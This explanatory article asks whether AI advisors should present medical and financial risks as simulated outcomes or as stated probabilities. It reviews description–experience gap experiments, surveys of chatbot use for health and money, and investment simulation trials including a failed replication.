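# Should AI Advisors Show Simulated Outcomes Instead of Stated Probabilities?

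## What it means to show a risk as sampled outcomes

People facing a risky choice usually learn about the risk from a number, such as the rate of side effects in a medicine leaflet or the odds of a loss in a fund brochure. A computer can also simulate individual outcomes at that rate and let the person look through them. An AI assistant can easily do either in the same conversation, so its developers have to decide which to use. The decision matters because people often choose differently after sampling outcomes than after reading their probabilities, which psychologists call the description–experience gap.

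If a user asks an AI assistant about a medical procedure with a 2% chance of a serious complication, the assistant can present that risk in at least five ways.

| Format | What the user sees | What chance does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "The chance of a serious complication is 2%." | Nothing |
| Count per 100 | "Of 100 people who have this procedure, 2 have a serious complication." | Nothing |
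| Picture of 100 people | A grid of 100 small figures, 2 of them in a different colour | Nothing, provided the designer colours exactly 2 |
| 20 outcomes, one at a time | A button; each press reveals one imaginary patient, with or without the complication | A great deal: most users see no complication at all |
| Histogram that fills up | Two bars, "complication" and "no complication", which grow as the computer adds patients | A lot at first, very little after some thousands of patients |

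The percentage and the count are stated probabilities, which give the user the risk as a number. The figures in a fact box, a table that gives an option's benefits and harms as counts per 100 or 1,000 people, are also stated probabilities. The picture is a representative set, which the designer composes so that its frequencies match the stated probability. Only the button and the histogram give the user an outcome sample, a set of individual outcomes that the computer has drawn at random. Simulated experience means learning about a risk from such artificial outcomes, rather than by reading a summary or living through real ones.

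Psychologists have long used this kind of button in laboratory experiments. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes the standard set-up, in which a participant sees two buttons on a screen, each representing a gamble with unknown payoffs. Each click draws one payoff from that gamble. In the most common version, the participant clicks for free, stops at will, and then makes one choice that counts. The paper treats description and experience as two ends of a continuum and places natural frequencies (counts of people) a little closer to experience than probabilities are. The table above roughly follows this continuum.

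A probability distribution lists every possible outcome with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the procedure, the outcomes are a complication, with probability 0.02, and no complication, with probability 0.98. For an investment, the list may include thousands of possible returns. A random draw picks one outcome according to these probabilities, regardless of earlier draws. Pressing the button twenty times makes twenty random draws.

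Sampling error is the chance difference between the frequencies in a sample and the true probabilities. The probability that 20 draws contain no complication is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about two in three users who press the button 20 times will see nothing go wrong. About 27% will see exactly one complication, which makes the risk look like 5%, and the remaining 6% will see two or more. No user will see a rate of exactly 2%, because 2% of 20 patients is 0.4 patients. More draws reduce the error slowly, since its typical size is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of draws. For the procedure, that is 3.1 percentage points at 20 draws, 1.4 points at 100 and 0.14 points at 10,000, which is why the histogram becomes more stable as it fills.

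Calibration, a separate matter, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An assistant is well calibrated on this kind of question if about 2% of the patients to whom it gives a 2% risk go on to have the complication. If the true share is 6%, the percentage, the picture, and the distribution the computer samples from are all wrong. Pressing the button ten thousand times removes nearly all the sampling error, but the user still sees a risk of about 2%.

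### Instead of numbers, beside them, or on request

"Show people samples" can mean several different things, and evidence for one version does not carry over to another.

An assistant could show samples instead of numbers. The user in the example never reads "2%" and knows only what the 20 draws happen to contain, so any sampling error affects the user's belief directly. Most laboratory studies of the description–experience gap use this design, because the experimenters wanted to compare people who only read descriptions with people who only sampled.

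The assistant could also show samples beside numbers. A user might then read "2%" and watch 20 simulated patients come through unharmed. The number may not correct the impression left by the sample. Hertwig and Wulff's review reports that when people have both a description and their own experience, they often give more weight to the experience and sometimes ignore the description altogether. A warning also has more influence at the start of a decision than after a run of safe experiences. Much of that research concerns real consequences or repeated gambles, so applying it to a chat window is an inference, but it suggests showing the number before the user draws any samples.

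A third design shows the stated probability by default and offers samples on request. Most users would probably never ask, and those who did might be unusually anxious or careful, so comparing them with other users would be a poor way to measure the effect of seeing samples. Users could also choose when to stop sampling, so someone who hopes a procedure is safe could quit after eight good outcomes.

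### Why the format matters for AI advice

How chatbots present risk matters in practice because many people already ask them about their health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Since July 2026, US users have also been able to connect their medical records, which could allow ChatGPT to give risk figures for a particular person. Those would be more useful than a population average but harder for the user to check. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose. Many had needs like those of the user in the running example, with 22% of adults looking for information about treatments and 15% using a chatbot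 to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of those who used chatbots for health found the information unhelpful.

The figures for money are lower and agree less well. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, found that 25% had used AI for their finances in some way. Based on what they learned, 9% had made a saving, budgeting or spending decision, and 5% had made a specific investment. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* gives Gallup's figure of 18%, but only among people who had sought financial guidance in the past year. Three-quarters of Americans had done so, which makes the figure 13 or 14% of all adults. 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

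The largest trial so far of whether people follow AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve…*, recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, in July 2025. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied how much the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete or general advice, and whether they included personal details about the participant. A control group talked with the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

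By comparison, the rate in the control group, who talked about hobbies, was 59.5%. Those chats also contained suggestions, so some people may really have followed one, while others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Discussing a personal problem added about 16 points. Personal details raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. More worryingly, people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. They still reported following more than 60% of the advice that a grading model had classed as high or very high stakes. People who had discussed a problem scored lower on well-being straight after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ.

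The trial has limits that bear on the 2% procedure. The researchers relied on participants' own reports and filtered out replies that a second model flagged as harmful. Most of the advice was also everyday and non-technical, so the trial shows that people act on suggestions but not how they treat a stated risk. In a later experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes…*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but those who talked to it made the same donation decisions as everyone else. Donations are a special case, since people may already have settled views about charity. But Maier and colleagues measured people's actual decisions instead of relying on what they remembered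 or claimed, as Luettgau and colleagues did. AI advice seems to influence people often, but nobody has measured well by how much.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed AI's financial advice. They asked about 1,000 US adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest, and kept 952 usable responses. Of these respondents, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months, far more than in national surveys, perhaps because people on a paid online survey panel use AI more. The researchers then created 1,000 artificial people, each starting work at 22 with no savings. For every year of each life, the program took a prompt from a respondent in similar circumstances, swapped in the artificial person's own age, income and savings, and sent it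 to GPT-5.2. Another model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then drew that year's pay, job losses and market returns at random.

The advice was decent by the standards of economic theory. More than 99% of the artificial people ended up owning shares, compared with two-thirds of the survey respondents, and virtually all had a sizeable savings buffer by age 30. Shares made up about 65% of their financial wealth on average, and that proportion fell after age 45. The advice also relied on rules of thumb. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and spending fell by around half after a job loss, even when people had savings to draw on. A run with Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

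The wording of a prompt affected how much wealth the advice would produce. Prompts by women led to $59,890 less wealth at age 60 than prompts by men, a gap of about 4%, and prompts by people with low financial literacy led to a gap of similar size. For people who had never used AI for financial advice, the gap was nearly 6%, or $99,797. To learn why men and women got different advice, Choukhmane and colleagues attached random gender labels to otherwise identical prompts. Two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from what men and women asked, and one-third came from how the model treated the label. The wealth figures assume that people follow the advice, which the study did not test.

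The researchers needed 1,000 sampled lifetimes to evaluate the advice, yet in their worked example, a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 a year gets only a saving range and a suggestion to buy a total-market index fund. The advice includes no probability or picture of how the investment might turn out. An assistant with a similar simulator could show that user a few dozen of the lifetimes.

Neither the UK trial nor the simulation compared a number with a sample. A cleaner test would hold the advice constant and change only its presentation. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses a similar design with Korean pension products. Participants built a portfolio, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. One part of the experiment varied the advice itself by using two models, since GPT-4 Turbo produced riskier portfolios than GPT-4o from identical information. The other varied only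 whether a verbal rationale came with the numbers. Replacing that rationale with 20 sampled outcomes would test the effect of showing samples.

### Two hopes and two fears

Sampled outcomes might help people both understand a risk and act on it. A patient considering a procedure for the first time has no experience of it, and "2%" may mean little more than "small". Hertwig and Wulff describe learning from experience as relatively effortless and as immediately authoritative for the person who has it. Watching simulated patients undergo the procedure one after another, with an occasional complication, might give the number some meaning. People can also repeat a risk figure correctly and still decide as if they had never heard it. If experience tends to override description, a simulation might influence their decisions when the figure does not.

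One objection is that users may never see rare harms. Two in three users would see 20 outcomes of the procedure without a complication, even though a 2% complication rate is common by medical standards. Hertwig and Wulff give a more extreme example. If 2 in 10,000 children have a seizure after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a doctor has to give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing one. A user would have to press a button that many times for the same chance, which nobody will do.

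The last fear is that whoever selects the sample can determine what people choose. The more effectively the format influences people, the more serious this fear becomes, because a misleading sample would influence them too. An advisor that makes 1,000 fair draws for the procedure will get about 20 complications. It could then show 20 patients who all had complications, or 20 who had none, and every patient shown would be a genuine draw.

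## How choices change when people sample a risk instead of reading it

Most of what psychologists know about sampled outcomes comes from small gambles for money. In one of the best known, people choose between a 10% chance of losing 32 and a sure loss of 3. When they read the odds, 36% take the gamble, compared with 72% when they learn about the options by sampling.

The figures come from a 2004 experiment by Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, which *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) uses to introduce the field. The samplers used the two-button set-up, with free draws followed by one choice that counted. A sampler might press one button four times and get 0 each time, then press the other twice and get −3 both times. The readers faced the same choice with the odds printed on the screen, and the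 researchers compared how many people in each group gambled.

Half of the samplers in that experiment made 15 draws or fewer across the two buttons. Someone who presses the gamble seven or eight times has slightly less than an even chance of never seeing the loss of 32, and to those who never see it, the gamble looks like a way to avoid a sure loss without risk.

The experiment also included gains, and gambles in which the large probability belonged to the main prize or loss.

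| Choice | Readers who gambled | Samplers who gambled | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% | Sure loss |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% | Gamble |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% | Gamble |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% | Sure loss |

The last column uses expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Every gamble in the table has an expected gain or loss of 3.2, slightly more than the sure amount.

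Sampling made people bolder in two of these problems and more cautious in the other two. All four involve a rare event, which this literature usually defines as an outcome with a probability of 20% or less. In the third problem, for example, it is the 20% chance of winning nothing. Samplers chose as if the rare event mattered less than its probability warranted, while readers chose as if it mattered more. Psychologists call this "as-if" underweighting and overweighting, because a sampler who never saw the loss of 32 doesn't know it exists and so hasn't misjudged its importance.

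Researchers also use two versions in which every press pays out. In the partial-feedback version, people see only the outcome of the button they pressed, so each time they must choose between learning about the other button and earning from the one they prefer. In the full-feedback version, they also see what the other button would have paid. An assistant that lets a user look through simulated patients is closest to the version with free draws, since nothing happens to the user until the real decision.

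### How large the gap is

Wulff and colleagues collected the raw data from 80 published and unpublished data sets, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices after free sampling and 2,208 people made 31,353 choices from stated odds. Hertwig and Wulff, who summarise the same meta-analysis, report an average gap between the two kinds of choices of 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky, and 7 points when both were risky. For rare events, with a probability of 5% or less, the gap was 13.3 points. Versions with partial feedback produced similar gaps of 22.7 and 7.9 points.

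Which figure applies to AI advice depends on the decision. Choosing between an insured savings account and a share fund resembles choosing between a safe option and a risky one. A patient deciding whether to have a procedure usually faces uncertain outcomes either way, so the smaller figure may be the better guide. However, this is an inference from gambles for money, and the smaller figure depends heavily on two studies, which supplied 56% of the choices between two risky options.

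Paying people according to their choices did not change the size of the gap, but the gap shrank as people worked through more problems. This may matter for an advisor that most users will consult about a serious risk only once or twice.

Wulff and colleagues found as-if underweighting after sampling in 21 of the 33 data sets where they could check for it. *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* (2021) reports choices that did not follow this classic pattern, although participants had learned the order of the probabilities well. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) found that sampling a risk and reading it can lead to different choices even when no outcome is rare and each has a 50% chance.

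### Small samples

The simplest explanation is that people who sample a risk see different odds from people who read its description. In the meta-analysis's studies that let people decide when to stop sampling, the median was 20 draws, or 14 when one option was safe. People missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases, and the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1%.

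Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error combined with prospect theory could account for the original result. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people overweight small probabilities that they read. Fox and Hadar proposed that people who sample treat the frequencies they see just as readers treat stated probabilities, but that those frequencies differ from the true probabilities.

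*Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020) explains how a group can seem to underweight a rare event when none of its members does. Suppose the event has a probability of 10% and everyone draws five times. Half the group never sees it, and the other half sees it once, which looks like 20%. In *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* (Kopsacheilis, 2017), people who read the odds treated a 10% chance of a prize as if it were about 20%, and a 25% chance as about 25%. If samplers respond the same way, those who saw the event once will give it a weight of at most 25%, and the rest will give it none. The group average is then at most 12.5%, well below the readers' 20%, even though everyone treats a given frequency the same way.

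Small samples also make decisions feel easier. Wulff and colleagues calculated that the average payoffs of the two options differed by about 40% in the samples people drew, compared with 19% in the problems that others read. People who had missed an outcome chose the option with the better average in their own sample 89% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had seen every outcome. If the same happens with an AI advisor, a user's decisiveness after seeing 20 simulated patients will be poor evidence that they understand the risk.

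### Recency and memory

People might also rely on the last few outcomes they saw, which would make an already small sample smaller. Wulff and colleagues split each person's draws into an earlier and a later part and checked which better predicted the final choice. The later part did better by roughly four to eight percentage points when people decided for themselves when to stop, but the order made no difference when the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

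Fading memory is therefore an unlikely cause, since the fixed sequences were longer on average and should have strained memory more. Wulff and colleagues suggest that people may stop sampling when the latest outcomes seem to make the choice clear, so those outcomes would naturally agree with the choice. Alternatively, people who can stop at any moment may keep a running judgement of each option, which gives recent draws more influence. The data do not show which explanation is right, but under either one, an advisor that shows every user the same number of outcomes would probably avoid the effect.

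Other tests suggest that memory plays a modest role. Kopsacheilis had 118 people learn the odds for virtual decks, either by reading them or by drawing cards. Some of the samplers later saw a table of every card they had drawn, up to a limit of 57, while they made their choices. The table narrowed the gap between readers' and samplers' choices but did not close it. People who could remember longer strings of digits did not sample more.

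Poor memory could, on its own, work against the underweighting of rare events found in people who sample. In *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment*, Zhang and Dai (2023) asked students to judge how strongly two things went together, such as a person's age and preferred cuisine. One group looked through individual cases, and another read a table of the same counts. The first group judged the relationships to be weaker, apparently because they remembered the frequencies as less extreme than they were. This kind of memory error makes rare events seem more common.

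People learn a good deal from a sample, but how much they seem to know depends on how they are asked. In *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave samplers 8 or 10 draws per option that matched the true probabilities exactly. Afterwards, the samplers estimated the risk more accurately as a count than as a percentage. Asking users of a simulation for a percentage could therefore understate what they have learned.

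### Not knowing which outcomes exist

Someone who reads "a sure loss of 3" knows that nothing else can happen, but someone who has drawn −3 six times can't rule out a different result on the seventh draw. Many people dislike unknown odds, so people who sample might choose differently from people who read the odds, even if the frequencies in their samples matched the true probabilities exactly.

Kopsacheilis dealt with much of this problem by having people sample colours and then telling them what each colour was worth before they chose, so everyone knew both possible outcomes. People also drew unusually many cards, with a median of 30, and missed one of the colours in only 10% of cases. Samplers still gave rare events less weight than readers did, but both groups now overweighted them. Readers treated a 2.5% chance of winning £16 as if it were a 16% chance. Samplers treated it as 9%, or 11%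 if they could see the table of past draws.

The evidence for that difference depends on the test. Curves fitted to each person's choices differed between people who read the risk and people who sampled it without the table, but a simpler comparison of average weights across all three groups found no significant difference.

### What remains when the sample is complete

Researchers have tried many ways of giving samplers accurate information. Some make people draw 100 times, some arrange the draws to match the stated odds, and some turn one person's sample into numbers for another person to read. Across such studies, Wulff and colleagues found an average gap of 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. They also searched their own data for cases where ordinary sampling happened to give nearly the right frequencies. Five of the six problems with enough such cases still had a gap.

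Aydogan and Gao ran the cleanest of these experiments, with 89 students in Rotterdam. They first measured how much each student valued additional money. They then used the answers to construct choices between a gamble and a sure amount that the student would find equally attractive if taking probabilities at face value. A preference for either option would show that the student overweighted or underweighted probabilities, rather than just having a general taste for safety.

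Each option was a virtual urn of 20 balls marked with amounts of money. Readers saw a description of the contents. Samplers had to draw every ball from both urns, one at a time without replacement, so they finished with the same information as the readers. Samplers could also take notes.

Students who sampled a risk overweighted rare outcomes less than those who read the probabilities, but they did not underweight them. The difference appeared mainly at extreme probabilities, with no sign of one between 20% and 80%. Even at the extremes, the evidence for individual probabilities was mostly weak, and only the difference at 95% reached the usual threshold for significance. The students' notes may help explain the remaining difference. Some students recorded every ball, while others wrote down the amounts without their frequencies or wrote nothing, so students shown equal information may not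 have remembered it equally well.

Aydogan and Gao tested only gains. Other researchers disagree about whether people underweight or overweight rare events after sampling. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. Some, including work by Glöckner and colleagues (2016), found more distortion after sampling than after reading. Differences in method probably explain much of this disagreement.

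The large reversal in the 32-against-3 problem seems to come largely from incomplete samples. An advisor that showed a user a representative set, with exactly 2 complications among 100 patients, should produce a smaller effect. If Aydogan and Gao's result carries over from money to medicine, the user might worry somewhat less about the complication than someone who only read "2%", but would not disregard it.

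### When one bad outcome has too much influence

Experience can also make people too cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids even cold ones. A person who gets a bad outcome early avoids that option, and so never sees the good outcomes that would correct their impression of it. Someone who is lucky early keeps choosing the option and will eventually find out about the risk.

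The caution can fade if people cannot avoid the activity. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers in which rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns became less frequent after a severe collision and stayed that way for at least two months. They increased again in the third month, but not to their earlier level.

Because the patients are simulated, a user who sees a complication can draw a hundred more patients without harming anyone, but a frightened user may not want to. If the first complication in the running example appears at the eighth patient and the user stops there, the 2% risk will look like 12.5%.

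### Why neither format is the unbiased one

The four gambles in the table suggest that neither format always gives people the more accurate picture of a risk. Readers chose the option with the better expected value more often in the two problems with a 10% chance of 32, where the rare event was a large sum. Samplers chose it more often in the other two, where the rare event was getting 0 instead of 4. Expected value is only a benchmark, since a person can reasonably pay a little to avoid a large loss.

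Stated probabilities also distort judgment. Hertwig and Wulff point out that mentioning a possible event can increase its psychological impact. In their example, a parent reads about vaccination on a website that lists only the vaccine's rare side effects, which makes those side effects seem more important. A fact box that also gives the rare harms of going without the vaccine may lead the parent to overweight both, so neither side gets an advantage. The same applies to an assistant that gives the complication rate of a procedure without the risks of refusing it.

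With a small random sample, by contrast, people are most likely to err by missing the rare harm. Which distortion matters more depends on the decision. If the main danger is that users will ignore a rare but catastrophic loss, 20 random draws are a poor choice. If users are refusing a good treatment because of a tiny stated risk, an accurate sample might bring their judgement closer to the odds.

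### When people have both numbers and experience

Experience tends to outweigh a stated probability when people have both, as Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) and others found. Hertwig and Wulff add that descriptions lose more influence as the task becomes more complicated. A long table of risks beside a vivid simulation may therefore influence choices less than a single number would.

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) also found that early warnings have more effect than late ones. Hertwig and Wulff say this is partly because the first choice tends to become the default. Someone warned before choosing makes a safe first choice and may stick with it, while someone warned later has to change a habit.

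Experience can strongly influence choices even when people have complete information. Erev and colleagues (2017) examined 14 well-known quirks of choice, most of which psychologists had found in people reading descriptions. Most of them disappeared or reversed after a few choices with feedback, although participants could still see the full odds.

Watching simulated patients is a weaker experience than making repeated choices, because the outcomes happen to someone else and the user has not acted. A simulation may therefore override the stated probability less than these experiments suggest. Kopsacheilis's history table, a written record of the draws, brought samplers' choices closer to readers', which is one hint about how to combine simulations with stated probabilities.

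Olschewski et al. (2023) note in *The future of decisions from experience* that most of this research uses a simplified task with two options and numerical outcomes. Real medical and financial decisions have more options, and their outcomes are harder to compare, so the direction of these effects is a better guide for advisors than their exact size.

### How people and language models respond to the same histories

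Language models can also choose differently when a risk is presented as a list of outcomes, which gives AI developers another reason to care about format. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices to 360 people in the US and 20 language models. They used three pairs of options, each framed once as gains and once as losses. One pair, for example, offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. Participants saw either the explicit odds or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They did not press buttons to draw the outcomes, as people do in the usual laboratory experiment, so the histories are more like a printed sample of outcomes.

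The researchers then measured how closely each set of choices matched a strategy of always taking the higher expected payoff. Choices made with histories matched it more closely. This fits Aydogan and Gao's finding that people distort probabilities less when they sample, although the two experiments differ in many ways.

The models moved away from the expected-value choices. Among the leading commercial models, the size of the shift depended on the type of model. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, changed only moderately. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the expected-value choices in both formats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted somewhat more. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed a lot. The division was less clear among models with downloadable weights, where most reasoning models also changed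 a lot.

Comparisons between closely related models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference. The leading conversational models came closer to expected-value choices when the history listed 100 outcomes than when it listed 20, so the longer lists were not overloading them.

The experiment used only three pairs of options, and one is hard to interpret because its expected values are so close. It offers a 33% chance of 100 (expected value 33) or a 34% chance of 96 (expected value 32.64). In almost half of all random histories with 20 outcomes per option, the slightly worse option will look better. Developers have also released stronger models since the experiment, and these may handle histories differently.

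Ge and colleagues' results still give developers reason to be careful. An assistant may give different advice when it reads a list of simulated outcomes than when it reads the probabilities. Developers also cannot safely use a language model in place of users to test how they will react to a new display, because in this experiment the same change of format shifted the choices of people and models in opposite directions.

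## Trials of simulated outcomes in investing and planning

Most laboratory gambles have only one or two possible payoffs, but a share fund can return anything from a heavy loss to a large gain. In 2013, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley tested simulated experience on this kind of investment with a program called the risk tool. The user splits a sum of money between a safe deposit and a risky fund, then draws one possible result for that split, which the program adds to a histogram. After the user makes some draws by hand, the program speeds up and fills in the rest of the distribution. The user can then try a different split.

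Kaufmann and colleagues compared a risk tool with a written description, a graph of the distribution, and draws without a graph. People who used the tool put more money in the risky fund, saw it as less risky, felt better informed and more confident, and estimated the chance of a loss more accurately. *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) lists the samples in the five original experiments: 133 students in Mannheim, groups of 190 and 362 people from a participant pool at the Yale School of Management, 212 workers on the online task site Mechanical Turk, and another 39 Mannheim students.

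The risk tool resembles the histogram that fills up in the running example. The user ends up seeing a nearly complete distribution, so these results are weak evidence about an advisor that stops after 15 outcomes.

### Choosing before and after sampling

In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015), students in Zurich chose an investment twice, first after reading about it and again after drawing simulated outcomes. Kaufmann's participants had made only 14.5 draws by hand on average, so Bradbury and colleagues required everyone to make 130.

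The students chose among five products. The safest paid a guaranteed 3.6% after a year, and the riskiest followed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with an average return of 8.2%. The other three limited the possible loss to 0%, 10% or 20% in exchange for part of the gains. Students first read the index's average return and the ranges its returns fell within in 50, 90 and 95 of 100 cases. After choosing a product, they drew 30 returns from the index and 20 for each product, then chose again. One of the two choices determined most of their pay, which averaged 26 Swiss francs.

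In the main experiment, about twice as many students moved to a riskier product as to a safer one. Six control experiments tested other explanations.

| Version of the experiment | Students | Moved to a riskier product | Moved to a safer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 105 | 35.2% | 16.2% |
| Instructions no longer praise the draws as a way to learn | 63 | 38.1% | 7.9% |
| Students learn their results only at the end | 71 | 25.4% | 8.5% |
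| Description includes a detailed bar chart | 80 | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Bar chart, simpler task and a comprehension test | 99 | 40.4% | 15.2% |
| Draws first, description second | 48 | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Draws first, and results only at the end | 69 | 15.9% | 18.8% |

The last two rows show that choosing a second time does not by itself make people take more risk. Students who drew outcomes first took about as much risk as the main group did after its draws, and reading the description afterwards did not systematically change their choices. Students who had seen the bar chart still moved to riskier products after the draws, but they felt no better informed than before, so one apparent benefit of sampling disappeared.

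Most of the students' estimates also improved. Before the draws in the main experiment, the median estimate of the chance of losing money in a year was 35%. Afterwards it was 25%, close to the true 23.3%. The median estimate for a gain above 10% rose from 23% to 30%, still far below the true 50.2%.

Large losses were an exception. The true chance of losing more than 20% was 9.4%, but the median estimate fell from 10% to 5% after students made their 30 draws from the index. The average error on this question still shrank because fewer students gave wildly wrong answers. Sampling error explains little of the drop in the median, since more than half of the students would have seen at least three such losses in their draws, a rate of 10% or more. An advisor could therefore show users a fair sample and still leave them underestimating the chance of a large loss.

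### How long the effect lasts

People can usually change an investment later, so a simulation might affect only their first decision. *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2016) tested this with 551 German adults, who split money between a deposit paying 1.8% a year and a stock index averaging 7.0%.

One group read a description with an easy-to-read bar chart of the index's possible results after seven years. Another drew at least 15 of these results by hand, and the program added more until there were 50. A third watched animated paths of the money rising and falling every half-year. At first, the group that read the description put 43.8% of their money in the index, compared with 51.6% for the group that drew final results and 49.8% for the group that watched paths.

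Simulation improved people's estimates slightly. The true chance of ending the seven years with a loss was 17.2%. Readers overestimated it by 14.2 percentage points on average, people who drew final results by 13.0, and people who watched paths by 10.6. Even those who watched paths thought, on average, that a loss was about 60% more likely than it was.

Participants then made 14 decisions over roughly three weeks, each covering half a year of the simulated investment. They saw their results after every period and paid a 1% fee on any money they moved. Among the 384 who finished, readers gradually took more risk and had 52.1% in the index by the seventh decision, close to the 54.8% held by people who had drawn final results. The simulations did not reduce trading or change how people reacted to gains and losses.

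Bradbury and colleagues conclude that simulation can replace some real experience of investing. On this evidence, people who use a simulation avoid a few years of investing less in the index than they will eventually want to. But the index usually rose, so real experience also tended to encourage people to take risks. The experiment does not show what happens when a simulation makes an investment look better than it is.

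### The failed replication

Lejarraga and colleagues rebuilt the risk tool with feedback from the original paper's first author and tested it in four studies with a total of 3,804 UK adults recruited online. They hypothesised that the tool would lead people to take more risk and understand that risk more accurately, and they registered their plans in advance.

Each participant in the first two studies made a series of 20 quarterly decisions about how to divide money between a stock and a deposit. Some first used one of four aids: a written description, a graph of the distribution, a button that showed single outcomes, or the risk tool. Others invested for 20 quarters before using an aid, and a control group had no aid. Everyone who used an aid had to explore a fully safe investment, a fully risky one and a mixture before continuing.

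In Study 1, the stock returned an average of 2.16% a quarter and the deposit paid 0.83%. Among people who had not done earlier rounds of investing, the groups with aids put 50% to 55% in the stock on average, compared with 52% in the control group. Perceived risk, confidence and how informed people felt did not differ between the aids either.

In Study 2, the stock had a 2% chance each quarter of losing about 70% of its value, which reduced its average return to 0.72%, below the deposit's 0.83%. Anyone who disliked risk or was indifferent to it should have put nothing in the stock. People who used the risk tool put in 56%, those who read the description put in 47%, and the control group put in 53%.

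The table compares readers with people who used a simulation. The figure for the Bradbury experiment is the first allocation, and the others are averages over 20 decisions by people with no earlier rounds.

| Experiment | Better option on average | Readers' money in stock | Simulation users' money in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury and colleagues, seven-year results | Stock | 43.8% | 51.6% |
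| Lejarraga and colleagues, Study 1 | Stock | 50.5% | 53.4% |
| Study 2 | Deposit | 47.3% | 56.0% |
| Study 3 | Stock | 52.9% | 54.8% |
| Study 4 | Stock | 49.7% | 53.9% |

Simulation users took slightly more risk than readers in every row. The difference averages about 3 points across Studies 1, 3 and 4, and the margin of error is roughly as large. The replication is therefore consistent with a small effect, but it does not support the larger benefits reported in the original experiments.

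The 9-point difference in Study 2 is harder to dismiss. Lejarraga and colleagues treat it as an exception to their general finding and suggest that the description revealed the rare loss better. Yet the wording they quote does not mention a crash. It gives the stock's average return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), and the amount £100 would be expected to grow to in the stock (£115.43) or the deposit (£117.91). For someone who split £100 evenly, it also gives the range of results after one quarter in 95 of 100 cases, which is £91.96 to £108.74. A crash would leave that person with about £65, well below that range.

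Readers could therefore see that the stock was worse on average without knowing why. People drawing outcomes were unlikely to discover that it was worse. The sampling error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws. The stock's standard deviation was 12.53 percentage points and its average return was only 0.11 points below the deposit's, so it would take about 13,000 draws to make the sampling error as small as the difference. In Study 1, about 31 draws would have been enough. When two options are this close, an advisor that simulates outcomes should also state the average result.

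In Study 2, investing for 20 quarters before using an aid made people more cautious. Across the four aids, they put 48% in the stock, compared with 52% for people without that experience. About a third of them would have experienced a crash. Those who then read the description were the most cautious group, putting 40% in the stock.

### Why the results might conflict

Lejarraga and colleagues found good evidence that careless participants were not the reason they found no effect. They had excluded people who failed two or more of six attention checks. The remaining participants invested more if they described themselves as risk takers and less if they thought a loss was likely. People with at least half their money in the Study 2 stock were 2.4 times as likely to reduce their holding after a crash as to increase it. The researchers also found no benefit from the tool when they analyzed only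 the most attentive, engaged or financially knowledgeable participants.

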